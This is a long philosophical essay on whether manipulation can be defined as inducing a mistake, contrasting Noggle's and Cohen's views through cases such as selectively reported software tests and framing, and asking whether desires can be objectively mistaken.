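- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influencer acts for his own sake
- making the target a pawn in a grand plan
- how little influence people would expect in that situation.

The more of these features an act has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. James's act has nearly all of them to a high degree, and it hardly matters that he leaves Jacques's rational control intact.

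A less dramatic case is Cohen's shrewd beggar, who studies passing families, picks a promising one, and waits until they enter an expensive chocolate shop to ask the father for money. The father's hand is already in his pocket, his children are watching, and it would be embarrassing to buy luxuries in front of a hungry man. If asked in the street a minute earlier, he would have walked on. Cohen says the beggar has manipulated the father, even though the father acts on his own values and falls short of no ideal.

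Noggle could reply that the beggar resembles the speaker who described the starving children in Rwanda. The contrast between the chocolates and the beggar's hunger is real, and perhaps the father should notice it more often. If he gives only to escape embarrassment, he may be making a mistake. If he gives because he suddenly sees how much better off he is, the beggar has been cunning, but it is hard to say what the father could complain about.

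Cohen also has an opposite case, in which someone induces a mistake but apparently doesn't manipulate. A man in a foul mood is waiting to cross the road when a passer-by asks if the street leads to the market. He knows that it does, but he doesn't want to talk, so he snaps "No clue!" The passer-by now has a false belief about what the man knows. If tricking someone into a faulty belief is enough for manipulation, the man has manipulated the passer-by. Cohen thinks he has only lied, because he didn't draw on how the passer-by thinks and his answer would have worked on anybody. That seems right as a report of how people use the word "manipulation", and it suggests that inducing a mistake may not be sufficient for manipulation even if it is necessary.

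Cohen's argument against definitions in general is less convincing. David wants to get to know a friend of Dina's, who will come to a party if Dina does. He tells Dina, truthfully, that she could make excellent professional contacts there. Cohen thinks David's hidden motive would be irrelevant if Dina had asked for his advice. But if David brings up the party himself, knowing that Dina is attracted to him, Cohen says that this is manipulation. He adds that we could not have learned this from any definition, because we need a feel for people to see when an ulterior motive matters. A simpler explanation is that Dina is likely to take David's unprompted suggestion as a sign of interest, and he lets her. She then goes to the party with a false hope, which is the kind of mistake that manipulation involves on the Mistake Account.

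Another difficulty is that Cohen relies on perception to determine which combinations of features count. If everyone in Smith's totalitarian country sees the school's slogans as ordinary education, it is unclear what would make their view wrong. Cohen could point out that the school exploits children's need for approval whether or not anyone notices. But he would then be using facts about the children to correct what people perceive, as an objective account does.

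### The 2026 exchange

Noggle and Cohen each present a view and comment on the other's in the first of De Marco and Davies's special issues, scheduled for September 2026. Four other philosophers are due to respond in March 2027. The Journal of Practical Ethics announced the two main papers on 31 March 2026, the same day that Noggle's revised encyclopedia entry appeared.

Noggle and Cohen disagree about whether manipulation can be defined. Noggle looks for a feature that all forms of manipulation share and other forms of influence lack, and offers the Mistake Account as the answer. Cohen takes the counterexamples to every definition so far as a sign that no such feature exists. In his encyclopedia entry, Noggle says we should conclude that trickery and pressure have nothing in common only after a serious effort to find what they share. That is reasonable advice, though he doesn't say how many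 failed attempts would be enough.

They also disagree about whether manipulation is typically bad. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that it isn't wrong as such, because no feature that might make it wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. Noggle believes that one such feature, the induced mistake, is always present, so Cohen's argument can't succeed unless Cohen is right about cases like Salami, described below. The argument also has a gap, because every act of manipulation might be wrong for some reason even if the reason varies, just as every house fire has a cause even though the causes differ.

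Cohen also argues that manipulation is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and get past psychological barriers where rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. In an example from his book, Michael gives Rachel excellent advice about going back to university. He plans to do the same himself, but he knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he keeps his face straight and his voice flat. Cohen calls this manipulative, and it is hard to see what is bad about it.

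The usefulness of Michael's flat voice would not by itself show that nothing is bad about it, since surgery is indispensable and the pain it causes is still bad. But patients regret the pain, while Rachel might not regret Michael's flat voice if she found out about it later. Noggle would presumably say that Michael gives her a small false impression to protect her from a much larger mistake, so anything wrong with it is slight and easily outweighed.

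In the encyclopedia, Noggle grants that the concept of manipulation is probably fuzzy enough that a broad, morally neutral definition would be neither incoherent nor clearly incorrect. He objects that such a definition would leave out much of what people mean, since they usually call an influence manipulative in order to criticize it. He adds that we would still have to explain why the bad cases are bad. Noggle and Cohen are partly disagreeing about how broadly to use the word. Cohen counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, which makes it easy for him to show that manipulation is often harmless.

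### Which cases would settle the question

Many of the examples in this debate can't settle whether manipulation always involves a mistake. Cohen opens his book with an ordinary morning full of what he calls manipulations, such as setting your alarm clock ten minutes fast and choosing clothes to impress people you are about to meet. Later in the same chapter he says that dressing well for an interview is normally not manipulative, though it may be under some descriptions. If the verdict changes with the description, the case shows only that people use the word loosely. The "open-label placebo", which Cohen gives as an example of open manipulation, doesn't settle the question either. Doctors tell patients that the pills are placebos, and the pills seem to help anyway. The patients have made no mistake, but few of them would say that their doctors had manipulated them.

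In a decisive counterexample to the claim that manipulation always involves a mistake, the target would have to make no mistake in her beliefs, including those about the influencer, or in her feelings or choice. People would also have to keep calling the influence manipulation once they knew all the facts, and even if the influencer's purpose were harmless. The case of James and Jacques doesn't meet this standard, because James wants Jacques to die and Jacques is wrong about what makes life worth living.

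Open influence is more promising, since it leaves the target with no false beliefs about the influencer. In another of Cohen's cases, Dan feels lazy and tells John that a maths problem is too hard for him, but that John will surely solve it in no time. John knows he has a weakness for this sort of flattery and sees what Dan is doing, but solves the problem anyway. If John does so against his better judgement, he has shown weakness of will and the Mistake Account applies. If he likes maths and has a free afternoon, he makes no mistake, but it is also much less clear that Dan has manipulated him, as we would expect if Noggle were right. In the camping trip case, however, the charge of manipulation still holds even when giving in is plainly the sensible choice, so it is better evidence against Noggle than the case of James and Jacques.

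Cohen's other strong candidate, which he calls Salami, involves no pressure. Gabby is indifferent between two options, one of which would greatly benefit Daphne. Suppose that Gabby would be equally happy to spend her Saturdays singing in a choir or working on Daphne's allotment. Daphne plans to involve her gradually rather than ask her outright to take on the allotment. She first suggests that Gabby water the tomatoes for a week, later that she share the digging, and finally that she take over half the plot. Daphne gives good reasons each time, and Gabby never learns of the plan. Cohen says that Daphne has manipulated her, although none of Gabby's decisions was irrational and she had no objection to the allotment to begin with.

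If Daphne had told Gabby the plan at the start, Gabby might have laughed and picked up the watering can, in which case it is hard to see how Daphne manipulated her. But Gabby might instead have refused because she dislikes being steered, even towards something she would happily have chosen. Noggle could then say that Daphne kept her from attending to a relevant fact, that someone was steering her. If such facts count as relevant, nearly all hidden manipulation will involve a mistake, but saying so becomes almost trivial, much like Klenk's rule against being manipulated. If they don't count, Gabby made no mistake, and anyone who agrees with Cohen that Daphne manipulated her has to accept that manipulation doesn't always involve one.

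## What makes a belief faulty

Whether Gabby made a mistake about the allotment depends on whether Daphne's plan was relevant to her decisions, and so on which beliefs she ought to have had and which she ought to have been thinking about. Objective standards are most plausible for beliefs. If the town's water is clean, a man who believes it is poisonous is wrong, whatever he and his neighbours think. Even people who doubt that there is a right amount of anger, or a right thing to want, usually accept that a belief can be wrong in this way.

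But people want more than truth from their beliefs. A juror who concludes that a defendant is guilty because she dislikes his face may be right, but she has judged him badly. A detective can also reason well from good evidence and still identify the wrong man. And a manager whose beliefs are all true and well supported can spend a meeting thinking about irrelevant ones. So there are at least three ideals: that a belief be true, that it fit the evidence, and that attention go to what is relevant. In 1996 Noggle listed truth and relevance but did not list evidence as a separate ideal. This omission matters because the same words can move someone towards the truth but away from what the evidence supports.

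### Six passes out of ten

An engineer wants his manager to install a software upgrade. Before any testing, the chance that the upgrade is safe is 50 per cent. A safe upgrade passes any given test 90 per cent of the time, and an unsafe one 60 per cent. The engineer runs ten independent tests, of which six pass and four fail. He describes the six passes accurately but doesn't mention the failures, and the manager assumes that only six tests were run.

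Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the confidence she should have. The odds that the upgrade is safe start at 1 to 1, and each result multiplies them by the probability of that result for a safe upgrade divided by its probability for an unsafe one. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. A failure multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, so one failure outweighs three passes.

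Six passes only: 1.5⁶ = 11.4, which is a probability of 11.4 / 12.4, or about 92 per cent.

Full record: 1.5⁶ × 0.25⁴ = 0.0445, which is a probability of 0.0445 / 1.0445, or about 4 per cent.

Suppose that this upgrade is one of the few that fail four tests out of ten and are still safe. The engineer has raised his manager's confidence that it is safe from 50 to 92 per cent, which brings her closer to the truth. The full record would have lowered her confidence to 4 per cent, much further from the truth. He has helped her if truth is the only ideal and we look only at her belief about the upgrade, but he has made her far too confident if her belief should fit the full record.

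The evidence ideal seems the better guide here. Out of every hundred upgrades with this record, only about four are safe, so an engineer who regularly makes such reports will mislead his manager about the other ninety-six. People who don't yet know the truth have to rely on evidence to find it, and he has made that harder for her.

A defender of truth as the only ideal can reply that the manager also falsely believes there were six tests, and her confidence depends on that belief. Suppose she had known that there were ten tests and that the engineer would mention exactly six passes whenever there were at least six. Safe upgrades pass six or more tests 99.8 per cent of the time and unsafe ones 63 per cent of the time, so the same report should have raised her confidence only from 50 to 61 per cent. Most of the damage came from her mistake about how he chose what to tell her, which is a mistake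 whether or not the upgrade is safe.

This reply works for the original case but not for a slight variation. The engineer truthfully tells the manager that six tests passed and four failed, and that the upgrade passed more often than not. Encouraged, she becomes 70 per cent confident that the upgrade is safe. She has no false belief about the tests, so if the upgrade happens to be safe, only the evidence ideal can explain what is wrong with her confidence. Saying that she has a false belief about what the results show would just restate the evidence ideal.

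In *Manipulation and Deception*, Cohen (2018) distinguishes these two versions. Deceivers give the target faulty information and let the target's judgement work normally, while misleading manipulators interfere with how that judgement works. Cohen counts a literally true statement as a falsehood if competent listeners would ordinarily take it to mean something false. By that test, the engineer who implies that six passes are the whole record is a deceiver, while the one who says "more often than not" manipulates without deceiving. On the trickery view, both are manipulators because both leave her with a faulty belief.

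"Fitting the evidence" could mean fitting only the evidence the target has, or also fitting evidence the influencer held back. Given what the manager had heard in the original case, and assuming she had no reason to suspect the engineer, 92 per cent was the right confidence to have. But if the ideal covered only the evidence the target has, a censor could never manipulate anyone by suppressing news, so it must also cover evidence the influencer held back. The table applies each version to the original report, assuming that the engineer meant to make her confident and that the failures matter to her decision.

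| Ideal | If the upgrade is safe | If it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief about the upgrade should be true | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| Her belief about the number of tests should be true | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Her confidence should fit what she heard | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Her confidence should fit the full record | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| She should attend to everything relevant | Manipulation | Manipulation |

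### Whether evidence supports only one response

The 4 per cent figure depends on the example's assumed starting figure of 50 per cent. In real life, a manager who has used the supplier for years might start at 90 per cent, and one who has had trouble with it at 10 per cent.

| Confidence before the tests | After hearing of six passes only | After the full record |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 0.5% |
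| 50% | 92% | 4% |
| 90% | 99% | 29% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 81% |

If several of these starting points are reasonable, several responses to the same ten tests may be reasonable too. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, disagree about whether this can happen. Defenders of "uniqueness" say that a body of evidence permits at most one rational attitude towards a claim, and "permissivists" deny it. *Plausible Permissivism* separates several versions of uniqueness. On one version, evidence never justifies more than one of belief, disbelief and suspending judgement. Another implies that two people with the same total evidence can never rationally differ. If that version is false, a belief that would be faulty in Tonya might be faultless in Irving, even though they have the same evidence.

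Roger White gives the best-known argument for uniqueness. Suppose the evidence at a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. Then she might as well take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random, since she would end up with a rational belief either way. But a juror who did this would be abandoning the search for the truth. White concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

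Permissivists point out that thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about a great deal, and explain this by saying that people apply different standards to the evidence. One juror may care most about not missing a truth and another about avoiding error, and each can think that her own standards are the ones likely to lead her to the truth. Her verdict then does not seem arbitrary to her, whereas it would if she thought a pill had caused it. White can still ask what makes her standards better than the other juror's. Willard-Kyle (2016), in *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?*, defends an extreme form of permissivism, on which two people with the same evidence can rationally hold contradictory beliefs, and argues that people with different interests need not endorse all the same hypotheses.

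Whether God exists is a popular example of a question on which the evidence permits more than one answer. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* lists replies to such examples. The believer and the atheist may have different evidence, since one may have had an experience that the other has not. Or the evidence may support only one of their attitudes. Both replies are hard to test, because nobody can write out everything that bears on a person's view of God.

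The dispute matters less for manipulation than one might expect, because a permissivist who allows a range of reasonable starting points can still agree that the engineer has led the manager astray. In every row of the table, hearing only about the passes leaves her more confident than the full record would, and in the two middle rows it leaves her nearly certain of something she ought to doubt. Only someone who thought all starting points were equally good would have no grounds for criticizing the engineer in this way.

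Cases are harder when the influencer moves someone from one permitted attitude to another. Suppose that Tonya's evidence permits her either to believe in God or to suspend judgement, and that Irving turns her from an agnostic into a believer by taking her to hear a magnificent choir every Sunday. Her new belief fits her evidence as well as her old attitude did. If something is still wrong with it, the fault must be that she believes because of the singing and not because of the evidence. An evidence ideal must therefore cover what a belief is based on, as well as its content, if it is to count Irving's influence as manipulation. Many religious people would reply that the singing is part of her evidence.

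### "Ninety survive" and "ten die"

Unlike the engineer, some influencers leave nothing out and still get the response they want through their choice of words. In one of Cohen's examples, two neighbouring shops charge 3 per cent more for paying by credit card. One shop describes the difference on its sign as a surcharge for cards, and the other describes it as a discount for cash. Both signs are accurate, but many people come to believe that the second shop is cheaper. The faulty state is easy to identify here because it is a false belief about prices.

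The fault is much harder to find when a surgeon tells a patient only that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation, and not that 10 die. In an experiment with two hypothetical cancer treatments, switching from survival figures to mortality figures raised the share of people accepting one of the treatments from 18 to 47 per cent. Yet both descriptions of the operation are true, and anyone who can subtract can work out one from the other.

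One answer is that there need not be a faulty state. Director argues in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* that the two descriptions can't deceive, because they contain the same information. The surgeon also doesn't trick the patient, as long as the operation really is the best way for her to get what she wants, because the belief he induces, that the operation is right for her, is then true.

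The second part of this argument proves too much. When the upgrade is safe, the engineer's manager also ends up with a true belief and may even be right to install it. If a true conclusion were enough to clear the surgeon, it would also clear the engineer. It would clear any liar, too, whose target would have agreed with him had she known the facts.

Another answer is that patients don't hear the two descriptions as equivalent. Yeo's *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* relies on experiments by Mandel, who used a story about a disease threatening 600 people. When Mandel described an outcome as "400 die", without adding that 200 would live, 64 per cent of participants said they took the number to mean "at least 400", and 30 per cent "exactly 400". In another experiment, when the numbers came with "at least", about 68 per cent of participants switched their choice when the wording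 changed. When the numbers came with "exactly", about 73 per cent chose consistently, and the framing effect disappeared.

If patients also hear the surgeon's numbers as minimums, the two descriptions tell them different things. In the crudest case, a patient treats every outcome the words allow as equally likely. She would then expect 95 survivors on average after hearing "at least 90 survive", but 45 after hearing "at least 10 die". Real patients probably give more weight to outcomes near the stated number, as Yeo recognises, but they would still misjudge the odds. The faulty state would then be an ordinary inaccurate belief, which the surgeon could prevent by saying "exactly 90" or giving both numbers.

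Other researchers have failed to replicate the finding that framing depends on this reading. Mandel's participants may also have reported whichever reading made their earlier choices look sensible. Yeo replies that doctors should avoid the risk anyway, since doing so takes only a word or two. This is good advice, but it doesn't identify the fault in a patient who fully understands the numbers and still responds differently to the two descriptions. Director also doubts that giving both numbers would be neutral, because patients may respond to whichever comes first, though Yeo cites evidence against this.

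A patient who would accept the operation under one description and refuse it under the other breaks description invariance, the principle that she should evaluate an outcome the same way under any two descriptions that obviously refer to it. She was inconsistent before she met the surgeon and will remain so whichever words he uses, but his words can affect which of her two answers she gives. If "10 die" would have frightened her out of an operation that is worth the risk to her, "90 survive" may help her see the risk more accurately. If the operation is not worth it to her, the same words may lead her to give the risk too little weight. No one can tell from the numbers alone how much weight a one-in-ten chance of death deserves in her decision.

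### Why relevance is the hardest ideal

An influencer can leave someone's evidence intact and still control what she attends to. Noggle points out that irrelevant facts can crowd out relevant ones, so that the target never uses what she knows. Cohen adds that relevant facts can do this too. If a doctor tells a patient the whole truth in enough detail, the doctor can predict that she will misunderstand it. The engineer could hand his manager a 400-page log with the four failures scattered through it. She would have the full record but would probably still believe that the tests had gone well.

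We need to know which pages mattered before we can say what is wrong with the log. We have no procedure for deciding this, a problem Noggle identifies with what artificial intelligence researchers call the frame problem.

The original problem was narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that early researchers used logical formulas to describe what each action changes. A machine might have one formula for how painting a box changes its colour and another for how moving it changes its position. It can't conclude from these that a box painted blue is still blue after someone moves it to the garden, without another formula specifying that moving a box doesn't change its colour. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 properties, a programmer might have to write almost 100,000 such formulas. Logicians have more or less solved this by finding ways to express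 a general rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Philosophers ask how a thinker with many beliefs can find the ones that matter without going through all the rest. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, the relevant fact may be that it can now fill the cup, if its job is to make tea, or that it can now reach the shelf underneath, if its job is to clean the cupboard. A programmer could list what is relevant to each job, but the robot would first have to recognise which situation it was in, and for that it would have to know which features of the situation were relevant. Hubert Dreyfus thought that this led to an endless regress. Jerry Fodor argued that no list could be complete, because anything might turn out to be relevant to anything else.

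Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, warns that philosophers have stretched the term "frame problem" to cover objections only superficially related to it. The warning applies to Noggle's use of the term. The frame problem is about how a thinker finds what is relevant, but an objective standard requires only that some things be relevant and others not. Some chess moves are blunders, even though there is no general procedure for finding good moves quickly either. The four failed tests were plainly relevant to whether the manager should install the upgrade, unlike the colour of the engineer's folder.

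The teacup example does show that relevance depends on the task. The four failures lower the manager's confidence from 92 to 4 per cent, but whether they should change her decision depends on how sure she needs to be. If she runs an ordinary office and would install any upgrade that was at least 80 per cent likely to be safe, the failures should change her decision from installing to refusing. If she runs a hospital and needs to be 99 per cent sure, she should refuse with or without them. If she is trying the upgrade on an old machine she was about to throw away, even a 3 per cent chance that it is safe may be enough, and she should install it either way. In the last two cases, her confidence is still far from what the full record supports, but the missing facts make no difference to her choice.

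This suggests, as a rough test, that a fact is relevant to the extent that taking it into account would change what it makes sense for the person to do. The test is objective, since people can be wrong about what would change a decision. Under this test, the engineer also doesn't have to read out all 400 pages. But it doesn't cover everything, because people often want to know things that wouldn't affect what they do, such as whether a friend suffered before he died.

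Cohen objects in his book that an ideal of attention asks too much of people. Noggle has argued that putting the salad at eye level can be trickery, because it draws attention to something that doesn't bear on what to eat. Cohen replies that a diner who takes the salad in front of him hasn't fallen below any standard. Nobody has time to study every dish, and people with limited attention can't do without the habit of going by what stands out. He thinks we should ask only whether people meet acceptable norms, which depend on convention.

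He is right that the habit is sensible, but a sensible habit can still make someone miss what he needed to notice, and an influencer can arrange for that to happen. The diner has missed nothing important if he would have been about equally happy with anything on the counter. But if he came in for the soup, and the manager has hidden it behind the salads because soup costs more to make, he has missed something that mattered to him, even if every cafeteria in town does the same.

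The facts about the soup are the same for every customer, but they matter only to those who want soup. Which facts matter in medicine also depends on the patient, and more is at stake. Suppose an operation carries a one-in-fifty risk of slight stiffness in the left hand, and the surgeon talks about the survival rate for so long that the patient forgets this risk. Forgetting it might make no difference to most patients' decisions, but for a cellist the risk might be the most important fact on the consent form, unless she has already decided to give up playing.

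## Whether desires can be objectively mistaken

Which facts are relevant to a person depends partly on what she wants. A stiff left hand matters a great deal to a cellist who wants to keep playing, and much less to one who wants to stop. But people may be wrong to want what they want. If so, an influencer could manipulate someone without causing any mistake in her beliefs, by giving her a desire she ought not to have.

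A belief about tap water should match the facts about tap water. It is less clear what a desire should match.

### Matching one's own judgement

Noggle (1996) proposes a modest norm for desires, that they should match the person's own beliefs about what there is most reason to do. He thinks that rational agents, just by being rational, have the goal of acting on the results of their reasoning. People usually fall short through temptation, but Noggle adds that someone may also have no desire at all to do what she thinks she should.

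When Satan tempts Christ with bread, he does not change Christ's judgement about the fast. If Satan had convinced Christ that God no longer wanted him to fast, Christ's desire for bread would have matched his judgement, and any fault would have been in that belief.

Noggle thinks that Skinner's students gave him a desire that didn't match his beliefs, because conditioning can create a desire without changing any beliefs. In a note, Noggle admits that this depends on how the trick worked. Skinner might instead have come to believe that his lectures were clearer or more interesting the closer he was to the door. His desire to move would then have matched his beliefs. The students would still have tricked him, but his mistake would have been a false belief about his lectures.

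This norm requires only coherence and sets no limits on what is worth wanting. A man who thinks he has most reason to collect string, and wants string above everything else, meets it perfectly.

People can also restore coherence between a desire and a judgement by changing either one. If Skinner came to believe that a doorway is the proper place for a lecture, he would be coherent again while still wanting to lecture there. An influencer who changes someone's desire and her judgement together therefore never makes her fall short of this norm. Noggle could reply that the new judgement is a belief, and beliefs should be true. But the belief that there is most reason to lecture from a doorway can be false only if there are facts about what people have reason to do. Philosophers disagree about whether any such facts hold independently of what people already want.

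### Hume's limits on criticising desires

The best-known argument against criticising desires in this way is David Hume's, from the eighteenth century. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that only something that represents the world can conflict with truth or reason. Judgements represent the world, but he thinks passions, which for him include desires, do not. His anger, he says, no more refers to something beyond itself than his thirst or his height does. He therefore concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the ...".

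Hume's claim about anger is hard to accept, since people are usually angry about something, and desires are about things too. But a defender of Hume needs only the weaker point that a desire isn't a description of how things are. In this respect, a desire is like a shopping list. If there is no milk in the fridge, an inventory of the fridge that includes milk is mistaken, but a shopping list that includes milk is not.

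Hume allows us to call a passion unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a false belief, as when someone wants a fruit because he wrongly expects it to taste delicious, or the person may choose means that won't achieve his end. Even then, Hume says, the real fault is in the judgement, and we lose the desire once we notice the mistake, for example by learning that the fruit is sour.

Hume's view still lets an account of manipulation criticise many desires. In one of Noggle's original cases, an advertiser gives the impression, without telling an outright lie, that a certain car will make its owner young, vigorous and attractive. A viewer who wants the car for that reason has a desire that rests on a false belief, and buying the car won't get him what he is after. Hume's diagnosis fits him if he stops wanting the car when he finds this out, but it gives no grounds for criticising his desire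 if he goes on wanting the car for its own sake.

Desires that conflict with the person's own judgement are a harder case. Hume says it is not contrary to reason to prefer what I acknowledge to be my lesser good to my greater, so he wouldn't have called Christ unreasonable for eating the bread. But he could describe the temptation as a conflict between calm desires, such as a general wish for what is good, and violent ones, such as hunger in the sixth week of a fast. People easily mistake calm desires for reason because they cause so little disturbance. Hume calls it "strength of mind" when the calm desires prevail. A Humean could say that a tempter attacks the target's strength of mind, and could count that as inducing a fault, though not a fault of reason. The same Humean could say much the same about akratic yielding to pressure.

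Hume's followers can't criticise a basic desire, which is wanting something for its own sake, if it rests on no false belief and doesn't conflict with anything else the person wants or thinks.

### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that some basic desires are mistaken. Parfit (1995) describes an imaginary man who cares equally about every day of his future except Tuesdays, which don't matter to him at all. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday.

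Parfit sets up the case to exclude every mistake Hume could point to. The man knows that Tuesday's pain will be much worse and that he will be the one suffering it. He doesn't think Tuesdays are sacred, or that suffering on them will make him a better person. Parfit concludes that the man's preference is irrational, because the fact that a pain will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

It can be rational to want something that one has no reason to want. In Parfit's (2001) example, a man falsely believes that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to. When judging manipulation, we should usually consider what people have reason to want, rather than what it is rational for them to want. If Irving shouts "Fire!" as a joke, Tonya's desire to jump is rational, but he has still given her a desire that she has no reason to have. The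 man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays has all the facts, so his preference is both irrational and one he has no reason to have.

Parfit did not think most desires are open to this kind of criticism. Nobody is irrational for loving cold showers or hating the squeak of chalk. He was criticizing people who care differently about equal pains because of an arbitrary line. In another of his examples, a man cares half as much about anything that will happen more than a year from now. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half.

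Real people draw less sharp lines, but Parfit thought that they make a similar mistake when they put off an ordeal even though the delay will make it worse, since an ordeal is no less painful for being further away. If the father whose son nags him for a phone sincerely decides that a quiet evening now is worth more than larger benefits in ten days, he is not akratic and does not violate the coherence norm. Parfit could still say that he is mistaken if his only reason for the decision is that the benefits are ten days away. A shop that encourages the same impatience with "buy now, pay later" would then be encouraging a mistake even in customers who fully approve of their own impatience.

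Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is limited support for the conclusion that desires can be objectively mistaken, and we can't infer much from it about most other desires. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, is persuaded by Parfit that people's ultimate aims can be irrational, but thinks he gives less help in finding plausible general criteria for which ones are. We can agree that it is irrational to ignore pain on Tuesdays without knowing whether it is a mistake to want a large house or revenge.

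### Street's reply

Sharon Street defended the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post about her paper, Street thinks he stops seeming irrational once we imagine him in detail, which we can do in two ways.

Perhaps his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he minds the agony as much as anyone would. On other days he schemes to make sure his Tuesday self suffers, and every Tuesday he tries to undo the scheme. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. We may think he treats this person badly, but that is a moral complaint and doesn't show that he is irrational.

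Or perhaps he doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. Street calls this version of him Indy and supposes that some odd turn of evolution made him this way. Every Tuesday he becomes as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals. Since he doesn't suffer in the ordinary way on Tuesdays, it seems sensible for him to schedule his operations then.

The blog post objects that Indy is no longer an example of what Parfit had in mind. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. So he may simply prefer to have pains when they won't make him suffer, whatever the day.

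The post uses a thought experiment to separate the two, in which Indy chooses when a machine will make him suffer. On Tuesday, it would give him the full experience of intense suffering, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday. On Wednesday, it would give him moderate suffering. If he picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he picks Tuesday, he really is indifferent to it, but he no longer looks sensible.

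A defender of Street could accept that Indy would pick Tuesday and insist that he is only very strange, since he would knowingly be getting what he wants. Most of us would still try to talk him out of it, which suggests that we think he is making a mistake, though it may only mean that we care more about his pain on Tuesdays than he does. Neither side has much of an argument beyond the example. But the dispute would matter to patients at a clinic that ran out of anaesthetic every Monday night and hypnotised them into indifference to pain on Tuesdays so that it could fill its appointments. We could object that the clinic had given them a faulty attitude to pain if Parfit is right, but we would need some other objection if Street is.

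### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn questioned whether a motive gives people a reason to act merely because it moves them. He imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, even though he isn't trying to hear anything. Quinn concluded that the state might explain why he turns on a radio but "does not make the act sensible".

In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss defend this verdict by arguing that the man would find nothing in favour of turning on radios if he thought about it. He doesn't enjoy it, and it doesn't benefit him or anyone else. He can't even tell by reflection that he has the disposition and has to infer it from watching himself. They hold that people have a reason to do something, in the sense that bears on rationality, only if it would be reasonable for them to conclude on reflection that they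 have one. The man would conclude that he has none.

They go further and deny that he wants to turn on radios, because he feels no attraction to doing so. On their view, part of wanting something is being disposed to feel attracted to it, and this is also how desires give people reasons.

Skinner in the doorway may have been in much the same condition as the man with the radios. If conditioning moves him towards the door without making it attractive to him, his students have given him an impulse that provides no reason to follow it. Both men also violate the coherence norm, since neither thinks he has any reason to do what he is doing. But Smithies and Weiss's argument does not count against an instilled desire that the person feels strongly. If the man with the radios came to be delighted by the thought of turning them on, they would say that he had some reason to do so, even if everyone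 else found his hobby odd.

### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers take a position between Hume's and Parfit's. They hold that a desire is mistaken if the person would not have it, or would not want to have it, if they were fully informed and thinking clearly.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels wretched and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Railton imagines an improved Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and never errs in choosing means to his ends. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear fluids if he were back in Lonnie's place, even though he knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find them.

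Lonnie-Plus has to give advice because his own desires would be a poor guide to what is good for Lonnie. He already knows everything, so he presumably has no wish to learn more, but learning more may be very good for Lonnie.

Hume could say much the same about Lonnie's desire for milk, which rests partly on his belief that it will settle his stomach. Railton's test also applies to desires that rest on no false belief. A man might want to be a lighthouse keeper and have no false beliefs about lighthouses, but have failed to imagine what the job would be like in winter.

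The answers depend on what the individual is like. Lonnie-Plus reasons from Lonnie's body, his tastes and the tastes he is able to acquire, and a traveller with a different constitution might benefit from drinking the milk. Railton accepts that some people may be unable to flourish without things the rest of us find repulsive. He would call a cruel desire immoral, but he doesn't deny that satisfying it could be good for the person who has it. The standard is still objective in the sense used here, because both Lonnie and his doctor can be wrong about what Lonnie-Plus would advise.

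How we do the improving also matters a good deal. *On the limits of idealized values* lists some possible improvements, including greater consistency, intelligence, willpower, dispassion and empathy. These can conflict. Facts alone might never persuade the man who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays, since he already has all the relevant ones. If the test also requires him to imagine next Tuesday's agony as vividly as if he were feeling it, he may well cancel the operation.

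Railton sees a related difficulty, which he compares to the way a measurement can disturb what it measures. Giving people unlimited information may change their personalities, and what they then want may reveal little about the people they were. He also admits that it is "a big 'if'" whether the order in which people learn things makes no difference in the end. Someone considering a career on the stage might learn about the applause before or after the lonely hotel rooms, and whichever they learn first may have a lasting influence on what they want.

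These difficulties are more serious if the improved person's attitudes determine what is valuable for the actual person than if they only indicate it. Railton thinks that Lonnie needs clear fluids because of facts about his body and circumstances, and that Lonnie-Plus recommends them because of those same facts. Lonnie-Plus's advice is then evidence of what Lonnie needs, and if we have imagined Lonnie-Plus badly, we can try to correct him. *On the limits of idealized values* uses the name "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that the improved person's attitudes make something valuable for the actual person. On that view, if two equally good ways of improving someone lead to different desires, there may be nothing further to decide between them.

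Michael Smith tried to make the test less dependent on the individual. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that basic desires escape criticism only if everyone would come to share them, given full information and the most coherent and unified set of desires possible. He used "everyone" to mean every possible being who could reason in this way. If everyone merely happened to want the same thing, a world of people who wanted something else would have a different morality.

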